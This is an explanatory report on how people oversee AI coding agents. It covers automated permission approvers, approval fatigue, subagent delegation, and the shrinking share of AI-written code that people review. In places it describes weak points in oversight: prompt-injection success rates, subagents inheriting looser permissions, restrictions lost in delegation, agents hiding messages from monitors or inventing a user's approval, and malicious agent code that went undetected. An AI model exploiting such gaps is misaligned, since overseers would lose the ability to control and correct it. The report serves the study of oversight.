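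The approver's effect is harder to isolate for attacks that plant hostile instructions in what an agent reads. In tests commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts against each of several Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But an average of 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with no approver, so nearly all of the resistance comes from the models themselves. The approver's effect is clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review.

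The least favorable result comes from an independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested auto mode in April on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. The user's goal was clear in each, but the request left open how far the agent's actions should reach or how risky they were. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the harmful actions overall, and 70.3% of those its classifier examined. Among the actions it examined, the classifier blocked harmful ones slightly less often than harmless ones (29.7% against 31.9%), so on these tasks its approval was no evidence of safety.

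Ji and colleagues say that this workload differs from Anthropic's and that the result therefore doesn't contradict the 17%. That seems right, and the classifier has changed since April. Still, a person would probably be most useful when there is ambiguity of this sort, because users often know which files or servers they meant, but nobody seems to have given people the same tasks.

Part of the difficulty is that both people and models usually judge the text of a command and can't see what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared six existing approvers on one benchmark and found harmful outcomes in at least 14.8% of cases with each. The paper's own approver, which first ran each command in a disposable copy of the workspace and judged the effects, reduced the rate to 6.7%.

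### Why people approve what they should refuse

Psychologists were studying people who supervise machines long before AI agents existed, and they distinguish several ways supervision fails. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Complacency is the tendency to stop checking a machine that has been reliable. Approval fatigue, unlike these two, would set in even if nobody trusted the machine.

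Complacency can return quickly after people see an agent fail. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, and exposure to a failure had no effect overall, but these results suggest that seeing a failure may keep people alert for about one task.

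In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), developers said that they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when they were in a hurry. The study warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may only reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work.

Knowing the risks doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about approving agent actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was nearly as high (61%) among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, and 43% among those who didn't. This association remained after an adjustment for how much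 people used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more carelessly.

Some users who seem to approve actions carelessly can't tell what those actions will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command whose effects the user couldn't reasonably have worked out from its text, even by reading it more carefully.

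Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" also describes a longer-term problem. When a machine does the routine work, its operator loses practice but still has to handle the unusual cases, which need the most skill. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, uses this kind of evidence to argue against laws that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what such laws ask of them, so the laws lend legitimacy to flawed systems. Requiring approval for agents' actions could likewise lend legitimacy to flawed agents if nobody measures what share of harmful actions the approvers catch.

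### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They summarize their thesis as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument starts with the user, who wants the work finished but must also look for reasons to stop it. Meanwhile, the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Users cope by taking shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do.

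People who approve an agent's actions do less of the underlying work themselves, so they get less practice at weighing evidence and noticing when something is wrong. People who learn a field while using an agent may never develop those skills.

Finally, companies use people's approvals to evaluate their systems and sometimes to train them, which can create a feedback loop. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers count approval as success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes the next round of oversight weaker still. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as approval doesn't reliably reflect good judgement.

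Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorize while a long plan is already under way. They also argue that better explanations won't solve the problem, because explanations require the same attention that people are running out of and can make them trust a system more than they should.

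Some steps of the argument have much stronger support than others. The fall from 17% to 5% fits the claim about fatigue, but a tired reviewer can recover overnight, and the thesis depends on lasting losses. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for lasting losses comes mostly from research into other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and from developers' accounts of their own experience. They present the feedback loop as a possibility and don't claim to have observed it.

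Dissanayake and colleagues found that self-rated beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, so if using agents erodes programming skill, oversight will probably suffer. But experience with agentic tools made no detectable difference to how many defects people fixed, and a single round of feedback nearly doubled the catch rate. With 36 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of experience. Settling the question would require planting errors in the ordinary work of the same overseers for months, and none of these experiments lasted longer than a day.

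## What does a person approve when an agent starts other agents?

In most of the experiments on approval, each person supervised one agent. But a coding agent can start other agents, so one approval from a user may cover the work of dozens. The user has usually approved a goal or an outline, and the first agent decides how to divide the work and what to tell the others. Subagents' permission requests can still reach the user, but when an automated approver is in use, it answers most of them.

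### How an agent divides a task

Suppose the shop's developer asks Claude Code to fix the double tax, and the agent splits the job. One subagent looks for the code that calculates tax, another prepares clean test data, and a third tests the fix. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, as of late November 2026, describes each handoff. Claude chooses a type of subagent by comparing the task with a short description of each type, then writes a message summarising the task. The subagent starts with this message, the standing instructions for its type and usually the project's instruction files. It doesn't see the user's conversation or the files the main agent has read. It normally works in the background and sends back a report, and the main agent combines the reports into an answer.

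Users can ask for a particular subagent, but Claude still writes its instructions. Most subagents also lack the main agent's tool for asking the user questions. The subagent preparing test data could request permission to run the command that erases old orders, but it couldn't ask the developer which database to use. The exception is a fork, a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation and the same tools as its parent.

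OpenAI offers a similar feature to developers who build their own agents. The July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Multi-agent* gives a model six actions for managing subagents, such as starting, messaging and interrupting them. Every agent can use all the tools the developer supplied, and there is no fixed limit on the number of subagents or layers of subagents. The developer can tell the model to start subagents only when the user asks, or whenever they would make the work faster or better. With the second instruction, and in Claude Code by default, the user may never have decided to use more than one agent.

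For the largest jobs, Claude can write a program that starts the subagents and passes results between them. Anthropic calls this program a dynamic workflow. Its *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* gives a range of dozens to hundreds of agents per run.

### What subagents inherit and what the user can see

Subagents in both Claude Code and Codex inherit the user's permission settings by default. The Codex column below is based on the June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Subagents*.

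| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Default permissions | The main session's permission mode and most of its tools | The main session's sandbox and the user's current approval choices |
| Permission requests | Appear in the main session with the subagent's name | Appear in the main session with a label for the subagent's thread |
| Default depth | Three layers of subagents | One layer |
| Default number at once | 20 subagents | Six threads |

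These inherited settings can override stricter ones that a developer chooses for a subagent. Suppose the developer configures the test-data subagent to ask before every command. If the main session is in auto mode, Claude Code runs the subagent in auto mode anyway. To get an approval prompt, the developer would have to write a rule that forces one for particular commands. Codex similarly applies choices the user has made during the session, including turning off approvals altogether, even if a custom agent's own file sets different defaults.

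Permission given to one agent can also apply to others. If a developer answers a background subagent's request by granting permission for the rest of the session, Claude Code applies that answer to the whole session, including the main conversation. A developer who means to trust only the subagent that runs tests may not realize that the permission covers every agent in the session.

Claude Code displays nested subagents as a tree, and for workflows it shows each agent's instructions, recent actions and result. But a user who doesn't look at these details gets only a summary, and an ordinary subagent that finishes successfully disappears from the task list after 30 seconds.

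OpenAI's Agents API is a service for running agents inside other companies' products. How much people can see of what those agents do depends partly on what the developer builds. OpenAI's October 2026 *Multi-agent* guide for the service describes a live feed that reports when an agent starts a subagent but can omit the messages between them. Developers can look up each subagent's saved history and trace any command to the subagent that ran it.

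### How one approval thins out

The first problem is that the user approves a goal before the agents have chosen most of the actions they will take to reach it. Before a workflow runs, Claude Code can ask the user to approve it, showing the planned phases and letting them read the program. The program shows how the agents will divide the work, but they choose most of their commands later. In auto mode, Claude Code asks for this approval only at the first launch and records a yes as consent to later workflows, even unrelated ones. If the user has also turned on ultracode, a setting under which Claude plans a workflow for every substantial task, auto mode skips even the first prompt.

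Restrictions can also get lost when an agent rewrites its instructions for a subagent. If the developer tells the main agent to leave live customer data alone, an ordinary subagent learns of this only if the main agent includes it in the task message. The main agent might write "reset the orders table and run the checkout tests", which summarizes the work fairly but omits the restriction. Anthropic advises users to ask Claude to restate essential rules when it delegates. Putting a restriction in the project's instruction file is safer because most subagents load that file. Rules that block a command outright also apply to subagents.

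Subagents often receive more permissions than their part of the task needs. On OpenAI's Agents API, they inherit the connected services and their credentials. If the shop had connected its live database, a subagent that only had to find the tax calculation would also get access to the database. Claude Code withholds some built-in tools from background subagents, but by default they keep the shell, file editing and every connected service.

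Harm that comes from a combination of acts is the hardest for an approver to catch. One subagent might save real orders in a shared folder so that the tests have realistic data. Another might publish that folder as a preview site so that colleagues can try the new checkout page. Each act is reasonable on its own, but together they put customers' addresses on the internet. A person who catches every individually harmful command could still approve both.

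### An illustrative run with 31 agents

Suppose an agent starts five subagents, each of which starts five more, and every agent takes 40 actions. The developer's one approval then covers 31 agents and 1,240 actions. By default, Claude Code allows a tree this deep but doesn't let all 30 subagents run at once. Codex's June defaults would have stopped the tree at the first layer.

If 7.2% of actions needed approval, as in OpenAI's snapshot of Codex use, the 31 agents would make about 89 requests. How much attention these take depends on how carefully the developer reads them. Let *r* be the number of actions each agent takes per minute, *q* the share that needs a person, and *t* the minutes the person spends on each request. One person can keep up with

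$$N = \frac{1}{rqt}$$

agents running at the same time. With two actions a minute from each agent:

| Time per request | Attention for 89 requests | Agents one person can keep up with |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 15 minutes | 41 |
| 30 seconds | 45 minutes | 13 |
| 1 minute | 89 minutes | 6 |

With 20 agents running, a request would arrive about every 21 seconds. A developer who needed 30 seconds for each would fall behind, even without doing any other work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines failures including this kind of saturation, in which the demands on oversight exceed people's ability to intervene.

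In Claude Code, saturation would at first only slow the work down, because a subagent that needs approval waits for it. The danger is that a developer with several stalled agents will be tempted to approve requests faster or to grant permission for the rest of the session. The last 39 requests would also come after the fiftieth, a range in which Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands.

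An automated approver would remove the queue and almost all of the developer's involvement. If a person decided on three actions in 10,000, as in the same snapshot, the whole run would produce an average of 0.37 requests for the developer. If requests arrive independently, about two runs in three would produce none. These figures are rough, since subagents that mostly read files would make fewer requests and ones that deploy software would make more.

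The tree also makes it easy to lose a restriction. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 30 handoffs has a 5% chance of dropping it. The chance that every subagent receives the restriction is then 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

Combinations of actions are even harder to review. The 1,240 actions form 768,180 pairs, so nobody could check every pair for harm, let alone every larger group. The only practical options are to limit what the agents can collectively reach or to review their overall effect before it leaves the sandbox.

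### How common are multi-agent systems?

Small groups of agents are already an ordinary part of coding. Claude Code includes subagents by default in interactive sessions, and Codex had turned them on by default by June. Workflows with tens to hundreds of parallel subagents are also generally available in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*. There seem to be no public figures on what share of sessions use subagents or how large the groups usually are. A tree of 31 agents is well within what the products allow but may still be unusual.

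Reid and colleagues say that, outside coding, companies already use agents to process documents and answer customers, but that agents are only beginning to interact across business units and between organisations.

### Finding the agent that caused a failure

A person who can't check every action might still review a failed run afterward and tighten whichever permission or instruction caused the failure, but they would first have to find the cause. Researchers in failure attribution study methods for identifying the responsible agent and step from the record of a failed run.

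*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose error ultimately makes the run fail. Step accuracy is how often a method identifies that exact step. Agent accuracy is easier to score well on, because a method gets credit for identifying the right agent even if it picks the wrong one of that agent's steps.

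A failure may have no single culprit. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes the step at which a failure becomes visible from the decisive step, whose correction would have prevented it, and notes that several steps in a run can pass this test. In the shop, the orders would have survived if the main agent had passed on the restriction, or if the subagent had checked the database address. Blaming the earliest error is a sensible convention for repairs, but it doesn't excuse the later agent, and it does little to identify which person could have intervened.

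The task has been hard for language models. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced an early benchmark, Who&When, and compared three ways of using a model: showing it the whole record at once, having it go through the record step by step, and having it repeatedly choose the half that contains the error. On the longer records, going step by step worked best when the answer had to be exact or within one step. Its advantage shrank when less exact answers were accepted, and those may be good enough for a developer who only needs to know where to start reading.

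Newer work still finds that language models struggle with long, noisy records. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) describes a lightweight method that generates no text. On Who&When, it identified the responsible step more accurately than methods based on language models, and took 79% less time than the fastest of them. *DCFA* (2026) also says that existing methods get worse on long records. This is discouraging for large trees of agents, which would produce longer records than the systems in Who&When that run for at most ten steps.

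Even the reported accuracy can be misleading. If the responsible step usually comes last, a program that always guesses the last step will score well without reading anything. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore credits a method only for its accuracy above that of the best fixed guess (first, middle or last step). Similarly, *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) leaves out agent accuracy because some agents are at fault much more often than others.

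It is less clear how well people do. *CatchBench* (2026) surveys the available tests, including the 184 records in Who&When, whose answers people verified. A model's score on these tests measures its agreement with the people who labelled the records, not how often a developer in a hurry would reach the same answer. In another collection, TRAIL, people marked 841 errors in 148 records, or nearly six per record, which gives some idea of how much a reviewer has to sort through. For a newer collection of 12,326 runs, researchers planted the errors so that they would know the right answers without relying on people's judgement, but planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

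### When agents cross organisational boundaries

All the agents in the shop example work for the shop, so someone there can at least change their permissions and read their records. Reid and colleagues at the research organisation Gradient Institute, writing for the Australian government, examine what happens when that is no longer true. They divide deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share.

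Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations let their agents interact according to agreed rules. For example, the shop might join a marketplace where its purchasing agent negotiates with suppliers' agents. In open environments, agents meet through public infrastructure with no central authority, and the shop might not know who operates the agent it is dealing with.

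The shop loses some controls with each move to a wider tier. The owner can approve the purchasing agent's budget but can't narrow the permissions of a supplier's agent, and would normally need the supplier's cooperation to find out what instructions that agent received. If the two agents agree on an order that neither company wanted, each owner may have approved their own agent's goal without anyone approving the order. Requiring the shop's agent to ask before buying anything would still work, but it wouldn't help with harm that arises among other companies' agents and then affects the shop, such as a supplier's agent passing on confidential prices.

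Reid and colleagues also consider agents that hide messages from their monitors, and cases where people gradually lose the ability to follow what agents communicate to each other. Their framework is more useful for working out who could prevent each failure than for estimating how likely it is.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act tacitly assumes that developers and users have clearly separate roles and that a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment. Both assumptions hold less well for agents. Responsibility can be split among the company that trained the model, the one that built the agent and the one that deployed it. The paper calls this the many-hands problem and argues that requiring providers to disclose information to one another doesn't solve it.

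### How subagents can reduce risk

Splitting a task among agents can make it safer if the permissions are split too. A single agent that does everything needs every permission, but a subagent that only looks for the tax calculation needs only tools for reading and searching files, so it can't erase anything, however badly the main agent words its instructions. Claude Code's built-in Explore subagent works roughly this way, and Codex users can set up their own read-only agents.

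Anthropic's documentation also describes a case much like the shop's, in which a subagent for querying databases runs every command through a short script that blocks any containing words such as DELETE or DROP.

However, a restriction can be looser than it looks. Another of Anthropic's examples, a "safe" research agent, lacks the file-editing tools but can still change files through shell commands. Claude Code can also give a subagent its own copy of the code, which protects the original files, but a command that reaches the live database will still erase the orders.

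Separate reviewers are another advantage. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that auto mode's classifier checks a subagent's task before it starts, its actions as it works, and its full action history once it finishes. If the final check raises a concern, the main agent gets a warning along with the results. That check might reveal a harmful sequence of actions that each looked innocent, but only after they have run. The leaked customer addresses would be harder to spot, because each subagent's history contains only half of the leak.

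Anthropic has also taken some steps to keep agents from inventing a person's approval. When the main agent receives a subagent's report, a header marks it as the subagent's words and states that any approval it mentions doesn't count as the user's. In auto mode, instructions generated by a workflow's program don't count as user requests either. These rules help distinguish what a person approved from what an agent said they approved. Credentials that record each delegation could make that difference easier to check later.

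Workflows can have agents try to refute one another's findings before the user sees them. Anthropic says this gives a more trustworthy result than a single pass, which is plausible if the agents make different mistakes. If they share a model and a misleading task description, they may well miss the same things.

Gardhouse and colleagues recount a public trial in which Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business in its office in 2025. The business lost money. Months later, Anthropic tried again with better models, better oversight tools and a second agent acting as "CEO", and the business did much better at its office. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Because Anthropic changed several things at once, the trial can't show how much the supervising agent helped, but having one didn't prevent losses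 when the business served a new group of customers.

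## Who approves AI-written code before it is merged?

In the shop example, the merge is the last point at which a person may decide, whether one agent wrote the code or thirty-one did. At Meta, an automated system has merged more than 330,000 changes without waiting for a reviewer. At another software company, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68% as AI came to write most of the code. In open-source projects, people now review most of the pull requests that agents open, though the only reviewer is often the developer who asked for the code.

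### From pull request to running software

Suppose the shop's agent has fixed the double tax and opened a pull request. Automated tests run first, and one of them might check the total for a purchase made with a voucher. Many teams also require an approval, sometimes from a specific person who maintains the changed files. An AI review tool may add comments within minutes. When the pull request meets the team's conditions, someone merges it or it merges automatically.

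The new version then usually reaches customers in stages. The shop might give it to 1% of them, watch for errors, and continue if nothing breaks. If something breaks, the shop can roll back to the previous version. Someone can also merge a revert, which is a new change that undoes the original one in the codebase.

| Step | What it can catch | How it can happen without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Failures that somebody thought to test for | They start automatically, and an agent may have written them |
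| Review | Whatever the reviewer notices | The team exempts some changes or accepts a model's approval |
| Merge | Nothing by itself | Auto-merge |
| Staged release | Failures that show up among the first users | A timer widens the release unless an alarm goes off |
| Rollback | Nothing new, but it shortens a visible failure | An alarm triggers it |

If a team lets code auto-merge once it passes the tests, an AI-written change can be written and merged without anyone deciding on it. If the team also requires a colleague's approval, auto-merge only saves someone from coming back to press a button.

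AI reviewers have mostly given advice and left the decision to others. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) examined 3,109 pull requests from a public dataset of AI agents' work on GitHub. Bots were the only reviewers of 281 of them, and none of those had a formal approval. Among pull requests with comments but no formal verdict, 45% of those with only bot reviewers were merged, compared with 68% of those with only human reviewers. But 20% of the bot-only group were still open, compared with 10% of the human-only group. This suggests that many of the bot-only pull requests had failed to interest anyone, so the lower merge rate doesn't show that bots are stricter.

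### How Meta merges changes without a reviewer

Meta has gone further and lets a model's decision replace a human reviewer's. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system Meta built because its reviewers were falling behind. In one year, changes per developer rose by 51%, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of that growth. The average change also doubled in size.

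Many of the changes that RADAR handles come from runbooks. A runbook is a prepared prompt that tells Meta's coding agent how to make one kind of change, such as removing code that nothing uses any more. A runbook's change goes through these stages:

1. Eligibility. Over the past 60 days, the runbook's changes must have caused no production incidents (failures in live services). People must rarely have reverted or rejected them, and enough of them must have landed, Meta's word for merging, to judge by. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that touch sensitive areas.
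2. Fixed rules. RADAR excludes open-source code, code that falls under the US financial-reporting law Sarbanes-Oxley, and anything that needs additional reviews.
3. Risk score. A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident. For runbooks with strong records, the change must be among the safest 50% of all changes. For most others, it must be among the safest 20%.
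4. Model review. A language model reads the code and looks for safe signs, such as added tests or pure formatting, and for risky ones, such as logic errors or security holes. It accepts the change only if every edit falls into a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
5. Validation. The change must pass conventional automated checks, which don't depend on a model's judgement.
6. Landing. The change lands after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A daily cap, between 10 and 2,000 changes depending on the runbook, keeps any one of them from flooding the codebase.

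A change that fails at any stage goes to a human reviewer. Organisations within Meta can set their own thresholds, and one has loosened the risk-score threshold for bots' changes so much that it effectively relies on the language model instead.

Some changes skip most of these stages. A codemod is a program that makes the same kind of edit across many files. If it involves no AI, Meta can approve the codemod once and accept everything it produces. That approval is a stronger check than approval of a runbook, because the codemod's rules fully determine its edits, while a model may carry out a runbook's instructions differently each time.

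Under a separate process, people who submit changes can land them immediately and have a colleague review them afterward. By default, a change must be among the safest 5% to qualify, and its author must have a suitable role and belong to a team that responds to failures. If the change also meets stricter criteria, no colleague needs to review it. The person who decides to land the change is its author, who may have used AI to write it.

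### Why Meta's low incident rate is hard to interpret

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues report that the changes it merged had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes at Meta.

RADAR chooses changes *because* they look safe, so they should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. Adams and colleagues give an example of how well the risk score can sort changes: flagging the riskiest 10% catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The remaining 90% then contain the other 40%, so the riskiest tenth causes incidents at

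$$\frac{0.60/0.10}{0.40/0.90} = 13.5$$

times the rate of the rest. That gap would exist even if the same people reviewed every change with equal care. RADAR also excludes sensitive code and looks for edits that barely affect what the software does, which could plausibly account for much of the rest of the fiftyfold difference. Its eligibility rule helps too, because a runbook that causes an incident is no longer eligible.

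A smaller problem is that the rates are shares of the changes RADAR *reviewed*, and it landed only 62% of those. If all the reverts and incidents came from changes it landed, the revert rate for those changes would still be low, at a little over half that of other changes, and so would their incident rate, at about one thirty-first.

Meta also relaxed the risk threshold during the rollout, from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues say that safety didn't get worse, but they give one pair of rates for the whole period rather than separate rates for before and after.

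A fair comparison would send human reviewers a random half of the changes that RADAR was ready to land. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes at random. They add in a footnote that experts examined all the incidents and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer". The wording is ambiguous, but it may mean that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught them either, which would be useful evidence.

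RADAR could still be a good idea even if it is no better than a person at spotting bad changes. If hardly any of the changes it handles are harmful, a reviewer's time is better spent on riskier ones. Adams and colleagues expect RADAR to free up that time. They measured how quickly changes landed and how often they failed, but not whether people now read the risky changes more closely.

### One company's move from human to AI review

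At Meta, the policy determined which changes could skip human review. At a mid-sized software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), human review became rarer as the volume of code grew. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

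The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The company made up the difference mostly with AI review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
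| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Nearly all of the fall in human review was in reviews with comments. The median reviewer's approvals without comments roughly doubled, while their reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. Approvals without comments held steady as a share of pull requests only because the number of pull requests also grew so much.

The percentages are also misleading because the total number of pull requests grew so much. People commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, even though these made up a smaller share of the total. The share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, which means the number of unreviewed pull requests rose roughly ninefold.

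A reviewer who approves code without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong. The study found little sign that reviewers treated AI-authored code more casually. Compared with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, AI-authored ones were about as likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more human comments. They also took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing. Human review seems to have become rarer for everyone's code. Late in the study, the company began automatically approving some pull requests after an AI review.

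The quality measures hardly changed. Reverts declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the week after opening an AI-authored pull request, a developer was more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but also more likely to open a new feature, by almost the same margin. These developers were apparently just busier. He et al. conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they don't rule out slower damage.

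### Open-source projects moved the other way

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed pull requests from 2,860 public repositories, which store a project's code and history. Each repository had at least one pull request from an agent and one from a person. In mid-2025, over half of the agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for people's pull requests. The median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours.

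Agarwal and colleagues describe this as developers being willing to merge agents' work unchecked at first, then moving to ordinary review. That may be right, but the early users of coding agents were probably unusual. Enthusiasts working alone may have merged much of the unreviewed code in 2025, and more cautious projects may have adopted agents later. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't explain the trend.

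Review was also uneven across types of change. In projects that merged some code without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. The unreviewed share of people's own changes stayed between 8% and 14% across types. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects chose which agent changes to review based on how risky the changes seemed.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) followed 2,135 public repositories of AI research software from 224 organisations. They counted a pull request as reviewed only if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it. About 80% of merged pull requests with no detected AI use had been reviewed, a similar share to early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with detected AI use, but this gap disappears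 when repositories are weighted by their number of regular contributors.

Review was rarest for "fleet operators", which Bodkin and colleagues define by volume alone, as the 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in some quarter. They draw no conclusion about whether these accounts used AI. In early 2024, before today's coding agents, only about half of the accounts' merged pull requests had a human review, and by March 2026 only 24% did. Part of this decline reflects a change in which repositories were active, since the March 2026 rate was around 40% in a fixed set of repositories. The accounts' share of merged pull requests rose from 4.7% to 15.2%.

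Reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code also fell, reaching 36% of their early-2024 level by June 2026 for pull requests with detected AI use and 46% for the others. Some of this drop would have happened even if reviewers had stayed equally attentive, because people now submit much more code and longer pull requests don't always need more comments. The pull requests without detected AI use also contain AI-written code that left no detectable trace.

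### How definitions reverse the trend

Whether people are reviewing more or less of the AI-written code depends heavily on what counts as a review and who counts as the author. The clearest case is the developer who tells an agent to write something and then checks the result. Agarwal and colleagues worked out who had taken part in reviewing each merged pull request, averaged over projects and over the whole period:

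| People taking part in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The rate of independent review for agents' pull requests depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is a tool, the developer who invoked it is the author, and that developer's check is self-review. By that count, someone independent reviewed 25.4% of agents' pull requests, compared with 48.0% of people's. If the agent is the author, the developer counts as an independent reviewer, and the rate for agents rises to 65.5%.

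As a meaningful check, self-review probably belongs somewhere in between. The developer didn't write the code and may well spot a mistake in it. They also know what they wanted, which a colleague might not. But they are unlikely to notice that the request itself was a bad idea, and they usually want the task finished. If the shop's developer had wrongly believed that vouchers were exempt from tax, they would have approved code that removed the tax altogether.

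The table's 34.5% and the 12% for February 2026 come from the same data. The 34.5% weights all projects equally and includes the early months, when review was rare. The 12% pools all pull requests from the last month, so large projects dominate, and it counts a pull request as reviewed even if only the invoking developer looked at it.

The choice of repositories can reverse the result too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests got no review of any kind. But in repositories that contained both agents' and people's pull requests, 71% of the agents' got a review, compared with 65% of people's. Those figures include reviews by AI. The shares that a person reviewed, with or without an AI reviewer, were almost equal, at about 30% and 31%.

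Even then, about a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests in those repositories were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with fewer than 2% of their comments on pull requests written by people. A person may give such an instruction after reading the code carefully, or may just be passing along an error message.

Comments and approvals are also easy to confuse. Chowdhury and Ferdous cite an industry report by Qodo, a company that sells AI review tools, in which 80% of pull requests got no human comments when AI review was on. At the company He and colleagues studied, about 79% of pull requests had no human review with a written comment by the end, yet people had reviewed 68% of them. The same company can therefore appear to have little human review or a lot, depending on which figure is reported.

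The opposite trends at that company and in open source do not contradict each other. The company study tracked all the code at a firm under pressure to produce more, where nearly every change had once had a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues studied public projects, where human review became more common only for agents' pull requests. At first, most of those that were merged had received no human review. Neither study planted errors, so neither measured how many harmful changes the reviewers stopped.

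### Was human review ever much of a check?

Perhaps losing some human review matters little because it never caught much, and tests and rollback caught or reversed most problems. Some evidence supports this view. At the company in He and colleagues' study, people silently approved half of all pull requests even before the push to double output. Duma and colleagues cite earlier research finding that ordinary code review is often a brief discussion among a few people that ends in quick approval. In the sabotage experiment described earlier, 94% of developers missed malicious code that an agent had added.

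But a weak check can still be useful. A 2014 study of three large software projects, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, linked participation in review to fewer defects after release. This is only a correlation, and well-run projects may also do other things that reduce defects. Adams and colleagues also list, among the benefits of review at Meta, that authors keep up their standards because they know colleagues will look at their code. A catch rate doesn't measure this effect, because authors fix problems before review.

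Relying on tests means relying on whoever writes them. An agent that misunderstands the tax rules may write the wrong code and then a test that the code passes. Tests that replace reviewers need more human attention than other code, but in the open-source projects above, they were among the agent changes that people reviewed least. Meta is more careful and excludes runbooks with "test" in their names from RADAR.

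Rollback works for failures that people notice quickly and can undo. If the new checkout page crashes, the shop can restore the old one in minutes. But if the page has been sending customers' addresses to a stranger, restoring the old version stops the leak but doesn't recover the addresses.

### Slow flaws and lost understanding

Flat revert rates are reassuring about crashes and obvious bugs, but much less so about security flaws, because the software may work perfectly until somebody attacks it. Most of the AI-authored code in He and colleagues' data was also very new. Its share of pull requests rose fastest after November 2025, and the data end in April 2026, so most flaws that took a year to surface would appear after the study ended. The check for follow-up fixes covered only one or two weeks.

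Reverts also depend on someone recognising that a change caused a problem, which may happen less often when fewer people have read the code. Developers often repair a bad change with a new one instead of reverting it. The number of reverts can also grow while the share of changes reverted stays steady or falls. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer opened 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts.

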